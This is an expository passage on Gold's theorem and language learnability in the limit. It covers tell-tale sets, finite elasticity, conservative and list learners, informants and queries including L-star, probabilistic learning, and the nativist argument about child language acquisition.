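The class of pattern languages has a property Angluin called finite thickness, which means that every string belongs to at most finitely many languages in the class. Any indexed family with this property is learnable, because the following procedure finds a tell-tale set for any language L in the family. The procedure starts with one string of L. Whenever some language in the family contains all the strings collected so far but lacks another string of L, the procedure adds that string.

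Each addition rules out at least one of the finitely many languages that contain the first string, so the additions must stop. Once they stop, every language in the class that contains the collected strings contains all of L, so none of them is a proper subset of L. A program can carry out the search because membership is decidable, although it can't tell when it has made the last addition.

The procedure can also stop in classes without finite thickness. In the class of all languages with exactly two strings, for example, the string *a* belongs to infinitely many languages, but once the procedure has collected two strings, only one language contains both. Keith Wright introduced a property called finite elasticity that covers such cases. A class has infinite elasticity if there are infinite sequences of strings w₀, w₁, w₂, … and languages M₁, M₂, M₃, … in the class such that each Mₙ contains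 w₀ to wₙ₋₁ but not wₙ. A class has finite elasticity if no such sequences exist. If the procedure never stopped, it would produce such sequences, so every indexed family with finite elasticity is learnable.

Wright also proved that if a class has finite elasticity, then so does the class of all unions of up to k of its languages, for any fixed k. A learner can therefore identify any union of at most ten pattern languages. This fails without a fixed limit on the number of languages. Each single string is a pattern language, so the class of all finite unions contains every finite language as well as the infinite language of the pattern x, and by Gold's theorem no learner can identify every language in such a class.

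Finite elasticity isn't necessary for learning. The class of all finite languages lacks it, since the languages {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on form an infinite increasing chain. The class can still be learned because each finite language is its own tell-tale set.

Small changes in a definition can remove these properties. If the variables in a pattern may also stand for the empty string, the string 0 fits the patterns 0, 0x, 0xx, 0xxx and so on, which all generate different languages. Nobody knew for many years whether the resulting class was learnable, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it isn't for several alphabet sizes.

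Angluin found a similar contrast among regular languages. She considered expressions that build languages from single symbols by joining and repeating parts, without any way to state alternatives. If "repeat" means one or more times, the class has finite thickness and is learnable. If it means zero or more times, the class is unlearnable when the alphabet has at least two symbols. To see why, let a block be any number of *a*'s followed by any number of *b*'s, where either number may be zero. For each *n* ≥ 1, the strings made of *n* blocks form a language in the class, and each of these languages is a proper subset of the next. Their union contains all strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, and it is also in the class because an expression can repeat the block any number of times. The class therefore has the Gold Property.

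### Rich classes with a fixed limit

Angluin's reversible languages are another learnable part of the regular languages. A regular language is zero-reversible if, whenever two beginnings of its strings share one possible ending, they share all their possible endings. Suppose such a language contains *a* and *ab*. These two beginnings share the empty ending. Since *a* can also take the ending *b*, so can *ab*, and the language must contain *abb*. The same reasoning gives *abbb* and so on. The class therefore doesn't include {a, ab}, and a learner that sees *a* and *ab* can infer an infinite language.

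We get the k-reversible languages by applying the rule only to beginnings that share their last k symbols. The class is learnable for each fixed k. But every finite language is k-reversible once k is greater than the length of its longest string, because the rule then never applies. The class of all languages that are k-reversible for some k is therefore superfinite, and no learner can identify it.

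A limit on the number of rules in a grammar works in the same way, and it covers far more than regular languages. Shinohara, in *Inductive Inference from Positive Data Is Powerful*, used elementary formal systems, which are logic programs that define sets of strings. Two axioms are enough for the language of all strings with some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s:

- *ab* is in the language.
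- If x is in the language, then so is *a*x*b*.

A pattern language needs only one axiom, which states that every string of the pattern's form is in the language. In another paper, Shinohara proved that systems with one base step and one induction step, like the pair above, define a learnable class. Shinohara's stronger result is that, for each n, the languages definable by length-bounded systems with at most n axioms form a learnable class. A system is length-bounded if the strings in an axiom's conditions are never longer in total than those in its conclusion. Such systems can define every context-sensitive language.

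Limiting the number of axioms helps because the resulting class has finite elasticity. If the class for some n had infinite elasticity, there would be strings w₀, w₁, w₂, … and systems with at most n axioms each, such that the i-th system derives every string before wᵢ but not wᵢ itself.

1. Every system derives w₀. Because the systems are length-bounded, they can only use axioms with conclusions no longer than w₀ to do so, and apart from the choice of names there are finitely many of these. So infinitely many of the systems derive w₀ from the same set of axioms, G.
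2. Choose one of these systems, say the i-th. It contains G but doesn't derive wᵢ, so G alone can't derive wᵢ.
3. The later systems that contain G all derive wᵢ, so each needs at least one axiom outside G. Again, only finitely many axioms are short enough to help, and infinitely many of the systems must use the same ones. Add these to G and go back to step 2.

Each round adds an axiom to the part that infinitely many systems share. After n + 1 rounds that part would have more than n axioms, which is impossible.

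Every context-sensitive language belongs to one of Shinohara's classes, because a finite number of axioms can define it. But the designer must choose n, the limit on the number of axioms, before the learner sees any examples. No single learner works for every n, since the classes together contain every nonempty finite language and many infinite ones. When n is fixed, a long list of unrelated strings may need more than n axioms, so the class leaves out many of the large finite languages that Gold's proof would use.

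### Conservative learners

The computable learner for Angluin's theorem can overgeneralise while it waits for the rest of a tell-tale set, then withdraw its guess even though no example has contradicted it. Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur (1992), in *Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning*, examined conservative learners, which change a guess only when it fails to contain an example they have seen.

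A conservative learner that identifies a class never overgeneralises on a text for one of its languages. If it did, no later example would contradict the guess, and it would keep the wrong language forever. Linguists have proposed that children follow a similar policy, the subset principle, by choosing the smallest language that fits the data.

Conservative learning is possible if a program can print a complete tell-tale set for each language and then stop. The learner guesses Kᵢ only after all of its tell-tale set Tᵢ has appeared, and keeps the guess until an example contradicts it. If no example contradicts it, the target contains Tᵢ and lies inside Kᵢ, so it must be Kᵢ. Lange and colleagues also give the converse, that every class with a computable conservative learner has tell-tale sets of this kind, provided the list may include languages from outside the class.

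Some learnable classes have no computable conservative learner. Lange and Zeugmann's example uses the problem of deciding whether a program halts. They number all programs and, for each k, let Pₖ be the set of strings with k *a*'s followed by any number of *b*'s, including none. The class contains every Pₖ. If program k halts after m steps when its input is its own number, the class also contains, for each r from 1 to m, the finite set of strings in Pₖ with at most r *b*'s.

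An ordinary learner can identify this class. The first example reveals k. The learner then runs program k for as many steps as it has seen examples. If the program doesn't halt in that time, the learner guesses Pₖ. If it does, the learner guesses the smallest language in the class that contains all the examples. The learner overgeneralises if the target is finite and the program hasn't halted yet, but it corrects the mistake later.

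A computable conservative learner for this class would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such learner exists. To find out whether program k halts, we present the learner with the strings that have 0, 1, 2, … *b*'s, in that order, continuing at least as far as one *b*. We stop when its guess contains all the strings so far and the next one. This must happen eventually, because the examples could continue as a text for Pₖ. Let t be the number of *b*'s in the last string presented. If program k halted after t or more steps, the class would contain a language with exactly the strings presented so far, and the learner would have overgeneralised on a text for it. So program k either halts in fewer than t steps or never halts, and we can run it for t steps to find out which.

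The class nevertheless has finite thickness, so Angluin's condition for computable learning holds. The ordinary learner succeeds because each example, even a repeated one, gives it more time to run program k. A computable learner whose guess depends only on the set of strings seen, not on the number of examples, fails on this class for the same reason as a conservative one.

### Approximate identification

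So far the learner has had to name the target exactly. R. M. Wharton studied approximate identification in 1974, and Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, studied Gold's theorem under any measure of distance between languages. The learner succeeds if the distance between its guess and the target shrinks to zero as it sees more examples. Exact identification is the special case in which any two different languages are at distance 1.

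Alves proved a necessary condition for learning in this sense. Suppose the class has the Gold Property, so it contains a chain L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ … and the chain's union L∞. Then a learner can succeed only if the distance between Lₙ and L∞ shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof adapts the locking-sequence argument. For any small distance ε, a successful learner has a finite sequence of examples from L∞ after which its guesses stay within ε of L∞, as long as the later examples also come from L∞. From some point on, every Lₙ contains all the strings in that sequence. On a text for such an Lₙ that begins with the sequence, the learner's guesses approach Lₙ while staying within ε of L∞, so Lₙ and L∞ are at most ε apart. Under exact identification, the distance between any two different languages is 1, so the condition fails and Gold's theorem follows.

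If the class contains all finite languages, the condition is also sufficient. A learner succeeds by guessing the set of strings it has seen so far.

We can construct a distance that satisfies the condition by giving the string aⁿ the weight 1/2ⁿ and defining the distance between two languages as the total weight of the strings that belong to only one of them. The distance between Lₙ and L∞ is then 1/2ⁿ. On the text a, aa, aaa, …, the learner that guesses the set of strings seen so far is within a thousandth of L∞ after ten examples. It succeeds without ever guessing an infinite language, so a learner that only memorises can meet this criterion.

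Alves gives a different distance, under which a finite language that shares s strings with L∞ is at distance 1/s from it. Strings outside L∞ don't affect the distance, so a language with 1,000 correct strings and a million wrong ones is only 1/1,000 away. Alves concludes that distances which make Gold's classes learnable amount to counting strings and have no relevance to how people acquire language, but the theorem doesn't establish that much. Alves argues that any such distance ranks infinitely many languages in the chain in the same order as counting would. But this is true of every distance that shrinks to zero along a chain of finite languages, including one that weights sentences by how often people use them. A distance based on frequency of use isn't obviously irrelevant to language learning, though it would still allow the memorising learner to succeed.

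### A list of guesses

Another way to weaken the criterion is to let the learner make several guesses at once. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) considered a learner that outputs a list of k guesses after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, every list contains the target. The learner doesn't have to indicate which guess is correct, and the correct guess's position in the list may change.

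Two guesses are enough for the class that contains L∞ and all finite languages. The learner always lists L∞ and the set of strings seen so far. Two guesses are also enough for the class that contains the set of all positive integers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. Charikar and colleagues discuss a version of this class with all the integers. The learner always lists the full set and "all but i", where i is the smallest number that hasn't appeared yet. Identification by enumeration already uses the second guess to learn the sets that leave out one number.

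Two guesses are no longer enough if we add every set that leaves out exactly two numbers. For any given learner, the following strategy produces a text that defeats it. Whenever the strategy starts or returns to a language, it first presents the smallest number in that language that hasn't appeared yet.

1. Present the full set until the learner lists it.
2. Choose a number i that hasn't appeared, and present "all but i" until the learner lists that set. If the full set is no longer on the list, return to step 1.
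3. If both sets are on the list, choose another number j that hasn't appeared, and present "all but i and j" until the learner lists it. There is now room for only one of the other two sets. If the full set is missing, return to step 1. Otherwise resume "all but i" as in step 2, with the same i.

If one of these steps never ends, the learner never lists the set that the strategy is presenting, so it fails on that set. If the strategy returns to step 1 infinitely often, the examples form a text for the full set, which is missing from infinitely many lists. Otherwise, the strategy eventually stops returning to step 1 and keeps some number i permanently. The examples then form a text for "all but i", which is also missing from infinitely many lists.

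Charikar and colleagues extend Angluin's condition by adding levels to it. A language L satisfies the condition at level 1 if it has an ordinary tell-tale set. For k > 1, L satisfies the condition at level k if it has a finite subset T such that every language in the class that contains T and is a proper subset of L satisfies the condition at level k − 1. A learner with k guesses can identify the class exactly when every language in it satisfies the condition at level k. The learner can be any function, computable or not, so the case k = 1 is the version of Angluin's theorem in which tell-tales only have to exist.

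An equivalent condition is easier to use. A learner with k guesses can identify a class exactly when we can divide the class into k parts, each of which an ordinary learner can identify. If we have such a division, the learner can run the k ordinary learners side by side and list all their guesses. For the converse with k = 2, we choose a set T for each language as the level-2 condition requires. We put a language in the second part if it contains the set T of some larger language, and in the first part otherwise. The chosen sets then serve as tell-tales within the first part, and every language in the second part has an ordinary tell-tale set.

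In the example with two guesses, we can choose T = {1} for the full set. Every "all but n" set that contains 1 goes into the second part. The "all but 1" set stays in the first part with the full set, and a learner can tell the two apart by waiting for the number 1.

Each additional guess makes some new classes learnable. For example, the class of all sets that leave out at most k numbers needs exactly k + 1 guesses. If a class contains every set that leaves out finitely many numbers, no fixed number of guesses is enough. The same is true of the regular languages, because they include every language that contains all but finitely many strings of *a*'s, and of all the larger classes in Gold's table.

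## What negative examples, questions and random samples change

Richer evidence makes the regular languages learnable, but extra guesses don't. For example, a learner can learn the class that contains L∞ and every finite set of strings of *a*'s if an informant, which labels every string of *a*'s "in" or "out", replaces the text. The learner guesses L∞ until the first "out" label appears, and from then on guesses the set of all strings labelled "in" so far.

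If the target is L∞, no "out" label ever appears, so the first guess is correct and never changes. If the target is finite, the informant must eventually present a string outside it. The learner then rules out L∞ and behaves like the earlier learner for finite languages. One negative example is enough here because the remaining languages are learnable from positive examples.

The recipe that defeats every learner from text fails against this learner. At stage 3, the recipe repeats *aaa* until the learner guesses L₃. An informant for L₃ can't repeat *aaa* forever, because it must also present *aaaa* with the label "out". After that label, the sequence can't become an informant for L₄ or L∞.

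### How far an informant takes a learner

Gold proved that a learner with an informant can identify the primitive recursive languages but not the recursive languages. Johnson reports that this holds for both testers and generators. The primitive recursive languages include the regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages, so all of these classes become learnable.

The positive result follows from identification by enumeration, because a program can list the primitive recursive languages and test whether a string belongs to any given one of them.

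No program can provide such a list for the recursive languages. This rules out enumeration, but some other computable learner might still succeed. In fact none can. Suppose that a computable learner f identifies every recursive language from an informant. We present all strings in a fixed order and choose their labels as follows:

1. Label the first string "in".
2. Consider two ways to continue, one that labels all the remaining strings "in" and one that labels them all "out". Both describe recursive languages, since a program can store the finitely many labels chosen so far. The two languages differ, and f must eventually guess each of them if its labels continue. So at least one continuation makes f change its current guess.
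3. Run f on longer and longer stretches of both continuations until the guess changes. Keep the labels that led to the change, and return to step 2.

These labels define a language on which f changes its guess infinitely often. A program can find the label of any string by carrying out the steps, so the language is recursive. Therefore f fails on a language in the class. The language need not be primitive recursive, because the search in step 3 has no limit set in advance, so the argument doesn't contradict Gold's positive result.

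*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates Gold's positive result for learners that need not be computable. For any class whose languages can be arranged in a list, some function identifies every language in the class from an informant. The recursive languages form such a class, because each has a program and there are only countably many programs. An informant therefore gives enough information to identify any recursive language, and computability is the only obstacle, since no single program can identify them all. With a superfinite class, a text does not give enough information to identify every language, even if the learner need not be computable.

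### Negative evidence with gaps or without labels

Gold's informants eventually label every string as in or out of the language, but a partial set of negative examples may not help. Suppose the alphabet also contains *b* and the class stays the same, so that no language in it has a string with a *b*. An "out" label on *b* or *ab* then rules out no language. A learner whose only negative examples are of this kind is in the same position as a learner of text.

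A learner might identify the target when it gets all the negative examples, and settle for a weaker result when it doesn't. Feldman and colleagues defined one such result, called approaching a language, in which the learner eventually abandons every wrong guess but may keep trying new wrong guesses forever. They proved that a learner can approach any context-free language from positive examples if there is a limit on how often each string repeats. The learner considers more and more grammars from a list and, among those that fit the examples, picks one that generates the fewest strings up to the length of the longest example.

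They also proved that no learner can both identify the target whenever the negative evidence is complete and approach it whenever some is missing. The small class shows why, at least if strings may repeat without limit. We can present the strings of L₁, along with some strings that contain *b* and are labeled "out", until the learner guesses something other than L∞. It must eventually do so, because otherwise the examples could continue as incomplete evidence for L₁, and the learner would never abandon L∞. We then do the same with L₂, L₃ and so on, adding more strings with *b* each time, so that every string eventually appears with the label it has in L∞. The evidence for L∞ is then complete, but the learner has abandoned L∞ infinitely often.

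Li and colleagues studied negative evidence without labels. Each example in their model is a pair of strings, exactly one of which belongs to the target, and the learner is never told which. Every string of the target must appear in some pair. Evidence like this could come from someone who knows only that two items belong in different groups.

Such pairs can be less informative than text. The first example in a text distinguishes {a} from {aa}, but the pair of *a* and *aa* is correct for both languages, and it may be the only pair the learner ever sees. Suppose that neither of two languages contains the other. A pair is correct for both exactly when it joins a string found only in the first with one found only in the second, or a string found in both with one found in neither. If such pairs can cover all the strings of the two languages, the learner may be unable to tell the languages apart.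 The pairs fail to cover all these strings only when the languages share a string and together contain every possible string, because then the shared strings have no partners.

Li and colleagues proved that a class is identifiable from pairs exactly when any two such languages meet this condition and every language has a tell-tale set. Any class learnable from pairs is therefore also learnable from text, so superfinite classes remain unlearnable from pairs. An informant helps because its labels show which strings are outside the target language.

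Pairs have an advantage when some of the examples are wrong. Consider the class of all sets that leave out exactly one number. A text with a single error can present every number and so fit every language in the class equally well. Every correct pair, however, contains the missing number. The learner can count, for each number, how many pairs don't contain it, and guess the number with the lowest count. The count for the missing number stops growing after the last wrong pair, while the count for every other number grows without limit. The learner therefore succeeds despite any finite number of wrong pairs, without knowing how many there are.

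### Asking questions

A learner that can ask questions chooses its own examples. In Solomonoff's method, the learner asked a teacher whether trial strings were acceptable. Computer scientists now call such questions membership queries. Horning warned that the method would subject the teacher to "an incredible barrage of questions" if the initial sample was large.

In the limit, membership queries and informants are equally powerful. A learner can create its own informant by asking about every string in turn, and a learner with an informant can wait until it labels the string the learner would have asked about. Questions can make learning faster, but they don't always. Suppose the target language contains only one string, made of twenty 0s and 1s. Each "no" rules out only one of 1,048,576 candidates, so the learner may need more than a million questions.

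In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed language is the target. The teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a string that belongs to only one of the two languages. In the lock example, the learner can propose the empty language, and the counterexample will be the combination. For the class that contains L∞ and all finite sets of strings of *a*'s, the learner first proposes L∞, then the empty set, and then adds each counterexample to its next proposal. If the target has m strings, the learner needs at most m + 2 proposals. The learner also knows from the teacher's confirmation that it has succeeded, which it can rarely know from a text.

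Angluin combined the two kinds of question in "Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples" (1987). Her algorithm, L-star, identifies any regular language and describes it by a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects the string according to the state the machine ends in. The regular languages are exactly those that finite automata accept.

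L-star keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are endings. Each entry records whether the beginning followed by the ending belongs to the target. L-star treats beginnings with the same entries as one state until some ending gives them different entries. Suppose the target contains every string of *a*'s whose length is a multiple of three, including the empty string.

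1. L-star asks about the empty string, *a* and *aa*, and learns that only the empty string belongs to the target. It forms one state for "yes" and one for "no", and proposes an automaton that accepts only the empty string.
2. The teacher gives the counterexample *aaa*. L-star adds this string and all its beginnings to the table.
3. So far, *a* and *aa* have the same entry, since neither belongs to the target. But adding another *a* to them gives *aa*, which doesn't belong, and *aaa*, which does. L-star adds *a* to the table as an ending, and this separates the two.

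| Beginning | Nothing added | *a* added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Yes | No |
| *a* | No | No |
| *aa* | No | Yes |
| *aaa* | Yes | No |

The table now has three different rows, and *aaa* has the same row as the empty string. After checking that *aaaa* has the same row as *a*, L-star proposes the correct automaton, which has three states in a circle.

Let n be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the target, and m the length of the longest counterexample. If two beginnings have different rows, some ending leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other, so the two beginnings must lead to different states. The table therefore has at most n different rows. Each wrong proposal leads to at least one new row, so L-star makes at most n proposals. For a fixed alphabet, the number of membership queries grows no faster than m × n², and the total running time is bounded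 by a polynomial in m and n. Identification by enumeration has no such bound, because the learner may have to reject all the automata earlier in its list, and their number grows at least exponentially with n.

Angluin showed in 1990 that no learner can identify all the regular languages within a polynomial bound using equivalence queries alone. These queries are also hard to answer, since few teachers could compare a proposed grammar with a whole language. Someone testing a machine, such as an AI system, can ask a membership query by running it on an input, but no single run answers an equivalence query. Angluin suggested replacing equivalence queries with tests of each proposal on random, correctly labeled strings. A proposal that passes enough tests is probably close to the target, but it may still be wrong on rare strings.

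### When absence counts as evidence

A learner that sees only positive examples may still infer that a string isn't in the language if it doesn't appear where expected. Linguists call such an absence indirect negative evidence. Gold's theorem also applies to learners that use this evidence, a point Johnson makes against philosophers who appeal to it to explain how children learn.

Absence becomes more informative if we restrict the texts. Feldman and colleagues considered limiting how often a string may repeat. A text for a finite language then has to end, and the strings seen by that point are the whole target. A class is then learnable if it contains any number of finite languages but only finitely many infinite ones, so the class of L∞ and all finite languages has a learner. The regular languages still aren't learnable, because they contain chains of infinite languages. One such chain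 contains, for each i, the language of strings with at most i *a*'s followed by any number of *b*'s. A text for one of these languages never has to repeat a string, so limiting repetition doesn't help.

Random samples are a stronger restriction. Suppose each example is drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution that gives every string in the target a positive probability and every other string zero. The learner is comparing L₃ with L∞ and knows that strings longer than *aaa* would make up 5% of the draws if the target were L∞. The chance of missing all of these strings would then be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in 100 draws, and about 2 in 10 million in 300 draws. A sample without them is therefore strong evidence against L∞, even though L∞ contains every string in the sample.

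This inference depends on the 5% figure. If longer strings made up only one draw in 10,000, 100 draws would miss them all 99% of the time, and their absence would mean little. To learn from absence, the learner needs some information about how often the missing strings would appear.

### Grammars with probabilities

Horning provided this information by attaching probabilities to the rules of context-free grammars. If several rules can replace the same placeholder, each has a fixed probability. If the grammar generates a string in only one way, the string's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules that generate it. For example, if the rules A → a and A → aA each have probability 1/2, the string aⁿ has probability 1/2ⁿ.

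The learner has an infinite list of grammars and a prior probability for each one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a grammar given a sample is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that it would produce the sample. The learner guesses the grammar with the highest product, which we can call its score. Although the list is infinite, the search is finite:

1. Find the first grammar on the list that could have generated the whole sample, and compute its score.
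2. Find a point in the list after which every grammar's prior probability is below this score. No grammar after that point can win, because the probability of a sample is never more than 1.
3. Compute the scores of all the grammars up to that point and choose the best.

Horning compared two grammars on a sample of ten strings, including *b*, *aba* and *bbaa*, with 32 symbols in total. One grammar generates every string of *a*'s and *b*'s. The other generates only strings with an even number of *a*'s, which includes all ten in the sample. The first grammar is simpler, and its prior probability is 256 times as high. But it gives a string of length k the probability (1/4)ᵏ, while the second gives it (1/3)ᵏ because it divides its probability among fewer strings. Each symbol in the sample therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second grammar by 4/3. The second grammar becomes more probable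 than the first after 20 symbols, and about 40 times as probable after all 32. Every example is consistent with the first grammar, but the absence of strings with an odd number of *a*'s is evidence against it.

If the prior probabilities are correct, this procedure has the lowest possible chance of guessing wrong at every step. Horning adds that wrong priors only delay the procedure, which still eventually finds a correct grammar as long as that grammar's prior probability isn't zero.

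Horning's learner avoids Gold's theorem because it only has to succeed on typical random samples. It may fail on a text designed to mislead it, but random draws have no chance of producing such a text in full. The target also includes the probability of each string, which the learner can compare with the string's frequency in the sample. Horning proved that these frequencies converge to the probabilities. With more than 200,000 draws, for example, there is less than a 5% chance that any string's frequency differs from its probability by more than one percentage point.

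Horning called independence between draws "the really strong condition". He thought it almost certainly held for photographs of particle tracks, whose shapes grammars can describe, and might be a good approximation for speech recognition. It didn't hold at all for some other applications.

### What the learner must know about the distribution

Angluin's "Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples" (1988) examined how much of this gain depends on assumptions about the distribution. If a language's strings may have any positive probabilities, a learner that must succeed with probability 1 can identify no more classes from random samples than from text. But such a learner can identify much larger classes, including superfinite ones, if the possible distributions form a list and a program can approximate their probabilities.

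A random version of the construction that defeats learners from text shows why random samples give no advantage when their distribution is unrestricted. Let f be any learner for the class that contains L∞ and every Lₙ, and suppose f identifies every Lₙ.

1. If every draw is *a*, the target is L₁. So there is a sample size N₁ at which f guesses L₁ with probability at least 0.9.
2. Give all strings longer than *a* a total probability so small that N₁ draws have at least a 90% chance of missing them. If *aa* had all of this probability, the target would be L₂, so there is a larger sample size N₂ at which f would guess L₂ with probability at least 0.9.
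3. Now give strings longer than *aa* a share so small that N₂ draws would probably miss them too, and continue in the same way.

The result is a distribution over all the strings of L∞. But for every k, f guesses Lₖ after Nₖ draws with probability at least 0.8, so f doesn't identify L∞.

*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) describes a related result that Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas published in 2025. If a learner's chance of naming the wrong language tends to zero for every language in a class and every distribution over its strings, the class is also identifiable from text. Random samples do allow faster learning of these classes, since some learner's chance of error falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

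### Learning by simplicity

"'Ideal learning' of natural language" (2007), by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, makes weaker assumptions than Horning did. It assumes only that some computable process, which may involve chance, produces the sequence of sentences. The sentences can depend on one another, and the learner doesn't need a list of grammars chosen in advance. The learner uses Solomonoff's method of giving each possible process a prior probability that roughly halves with every extra bit in the process's shortest description. It predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of all the processes, weighted by how well they fit the data.

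We can see why this discourages overgeneralisation by adding the length in bits of a grammar's description to the length of the sample encoded with the grammar's probabilities. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a sentence with probability p. If a grammar assigns 5% of its probability to strings that never appear, each sentence takes about 0.074 bits more than it would if the grammar excluded them. Over 100 sentences, the difference is 7.4 bits, which corresponds to the same 0.6% chance as before. If excluding the strings makes the grammar's description 20 bits longer, doing so gives a smaller total once the sample reaches 271 sentences.

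Solomonoff proved in 1978 that such predictions converge on the true probabilities. The expected total of the squared errors over an endless sequence is finite, and its upper limit is proportional to the length of the shortest description of the true process. Chater and Vitányi used similar results to show that the expected total probability the learner gives to ungrammatical continuations is also finite, so the learner can't keep overgeneralising to the same extent forever.

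However, no program can carry out this learner's calculations. To find the shortest description of a sequence, a program would have to determine which shorter programs eventually produce it, and that would require solving the halting problem. A program can find shorter and shorter descriptions, but it can't in general determine when it has found the shortest one. Chater and Vitányi acknowledged this by calling their learner ideal. Their result shows that positive examples can contain enough information to correct overgeneralisation, but not that a person or a computer can extract it.

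Their learner also meets a different standard from Gold's, since its predictions can become accurate even if it never settles on one grammar. How quickly the predictions improve depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. A language in which the true process takes a long program to describe can delay learning considerably.

### Samples that fit no language in the class

A sample may contain errors, or it may come from a language outside the learner's class. Feldman and colleagues assumed that errors occur at a known rate and with known probabilities. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju instead studied what they call the agnostic setting, where the examples can come from any distribution over strings, even one that matches no language in the class. The error of a language is the probability that a random draw falls outside it, and the learner tries to find a language in the class with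 the lowest error.

How fast a learner can reduce its expected excess error depends on whether some language in the class attains the lowest error. If one does, the excess can shrink almost exponentially with the number of examples n. A learner can achieve a rate of e⁻ᵍ⁽ⁿ⁾ for any function g that grows more slowly than n, and in general no learner can do better than e⁻ⁿ. This holds for every class whose languages we can list, even if the class isn't identifiable from text.

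But a class may have no best language. Suppose it contains all finite languages, and the distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many strings. Every finite language misses some of these strings, and adding one lowers its error. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju proved that learning can be arbitrarily slow when no language attains the lowest error. They constructed a class where, for any learner and any rate of improvement, however slow, some distribution keeps the excess error at or above that rate for infinitely many sample sizes.

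The positive result doesn't conflict with Gold's theorem, because this measure of error doesn't penalise a guess for being too large. If the class includes the set of all strings, the learner can always guess that set and have no error. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore also studied minimal identification, in which the guess must have the lowest error in the class and no proper subset of it in the class may have the same error. When the strings that can appear in the sample form a language in the class, the learner must identify that language exactly, so superfinite classes are unlearnable by this standard too.

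Minimal identification is possible at an almost exponential rate if at least one of the languages with the lowest error has a tell-tale set whose strings can all appear in the sample. Tell-tale sets alone aren't enough, because a distribution that doesn't match the language may never produce their strings. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju constructed a class in which every language has a tell-tale set, but learners still fail on some such distributions. If a deterministic learner succeeds on every distribution that meets the condition above, its chance of error on some other distribution is close to one half or higher for infinitely many sample sizes.

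## Children's first language and the argument for innate grammar

Gold wrote about children in the same 1967 paper that contains his theorem. Children seem to learn their first language from correct sentences alone, yet the theorem rules this out for the regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages. If identification in the limit is the right model of learning, Gold argued, at least one of three things must be true:

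1. The class of possible human languages is much smaller than theories of syntax suggested. Even if English is context-sensitive, many context-sensitive languages may never occur naturally.
2. Children receive negative evidence in a form that researchers don't recognise. For example, a child may notice that an utterance didn't get the desired response.
3. Something restricts the texts that children hear, such as the order in which sentences appear. If a string never appears in a certain context, the child could then infer that it is wrong there.

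Gold also restated the first possibility, saying that the child may start out with more information about its language than that it is context-sensitive. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, reject this restatement because a learner can succeed on a limited class of languages without any information about its limits.

Against the second possibility, Scholz (2004) objects in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* that Gold's positive result assumes an informant who eventually labels every string, and no child gets that much information. But children might need labels only for strings that separate the languages they would otherwise confuse. In the class containing L∞ and every finite set of strings of *a*'s, a single negative example was enough to rule out L∞.

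The third possibility could also supply negative evidence. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, gives an example from Feldman's work. If a child knew that every sentence of up to five words would have appeared by a certain day, the child could conclude on that day that any other string of up to five words is ungrammatical. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁵ strings of five words. Even if only one in a million were grammatical, the child would have to hear a billion sentences. Johnson cites an estimate that children acquire their language after about 4.28 million. Pinker thought a looser ordering might help, but reported that attempts to find one in parents' speech had been disappointing.

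### The argument in numbered steps

At a conference in 1960, Chomsky returned to the idea of a device that turns utterances into a grammar, later known as the language acquisition device, or LAD. He thought that a description of this device would be a hypothesis about what children bring to language learning. Levelt's *What Became of LAD?* explains that such a device can be helped to succeed either by narrowing the set of grammars it considers or by making its methods of inference more powerful. Chomsky and Miller chose to narrow the set. They put little faith in powerful induction because "stupid people learn to talk, but even the brightest apes do not".

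Gold's theorem seemed to support their choice, since no method of induction can identify every language in a class that is too wide. It became part of an argument for nativism, the view that children have innate knowledge of possible grammars or innate constraints on them. Johnson reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. If there are no constraints on language acquisition, then either children have negative evidence or human languages are unlearnable.
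2. If there are such constraints, they must be innate.
3. Children don't have negative evidence.
4. Human languages are learnable.
5. Therefore, there are innate constraints on language acquisition.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises 3 and 4 rule out both alternatives in premise 1, so there must be constraints, and by premise 2 these are innate.

Premise 1 depends on Gold's theorem. Suppose children learned language with the same general abilities they use to learn that dogs like meat. Nothing would then substantially limit the languages they might guess, and the class of these languages would have the Gold Property. The case for premise 2 is that children need the constraints early in life, and these seem too complicated for them to have learned by then.

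The argument can apply even if every human language is infinite. Pinker notes that a speaker can always make a sentence longer by putting "he insists that" in front of it, so human languages are infinite and don't form a superfinite class. But they could still have the Gold Property. For example, one version of English could allow at most one adjective before a noun, another at most two, and so on, while a final version has no limit. Each version is infinite and contains the one before it, and the unlimited version is their union. No learner can identify all of them from text. A nativist can reply that children never consider a limit of exactly seventeen adjectives, because their innate grammar has no way to express it.

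Johnson distinguishes this argument from the "logical problem of language acquisition". A child learning English might guess a language that also allows sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy", and no correct English sentence would contradict the guess. The child could solve this problem by giving up the larger language after going long enough without hearing such sentences. The same policy fails on the versions of English with different limits, just as waiting through 1,000 examples failed on L∞.

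Levelt thought that Gold's results, if they applied to natural languages, would mean that no language acquisition device could learn from text, with or without rich innate knowledge. But the theorem does not rule out a device that considers only a sufficiently narrow class of languages, which is what Chomsky had proposed.

### Narrowing the child's choices

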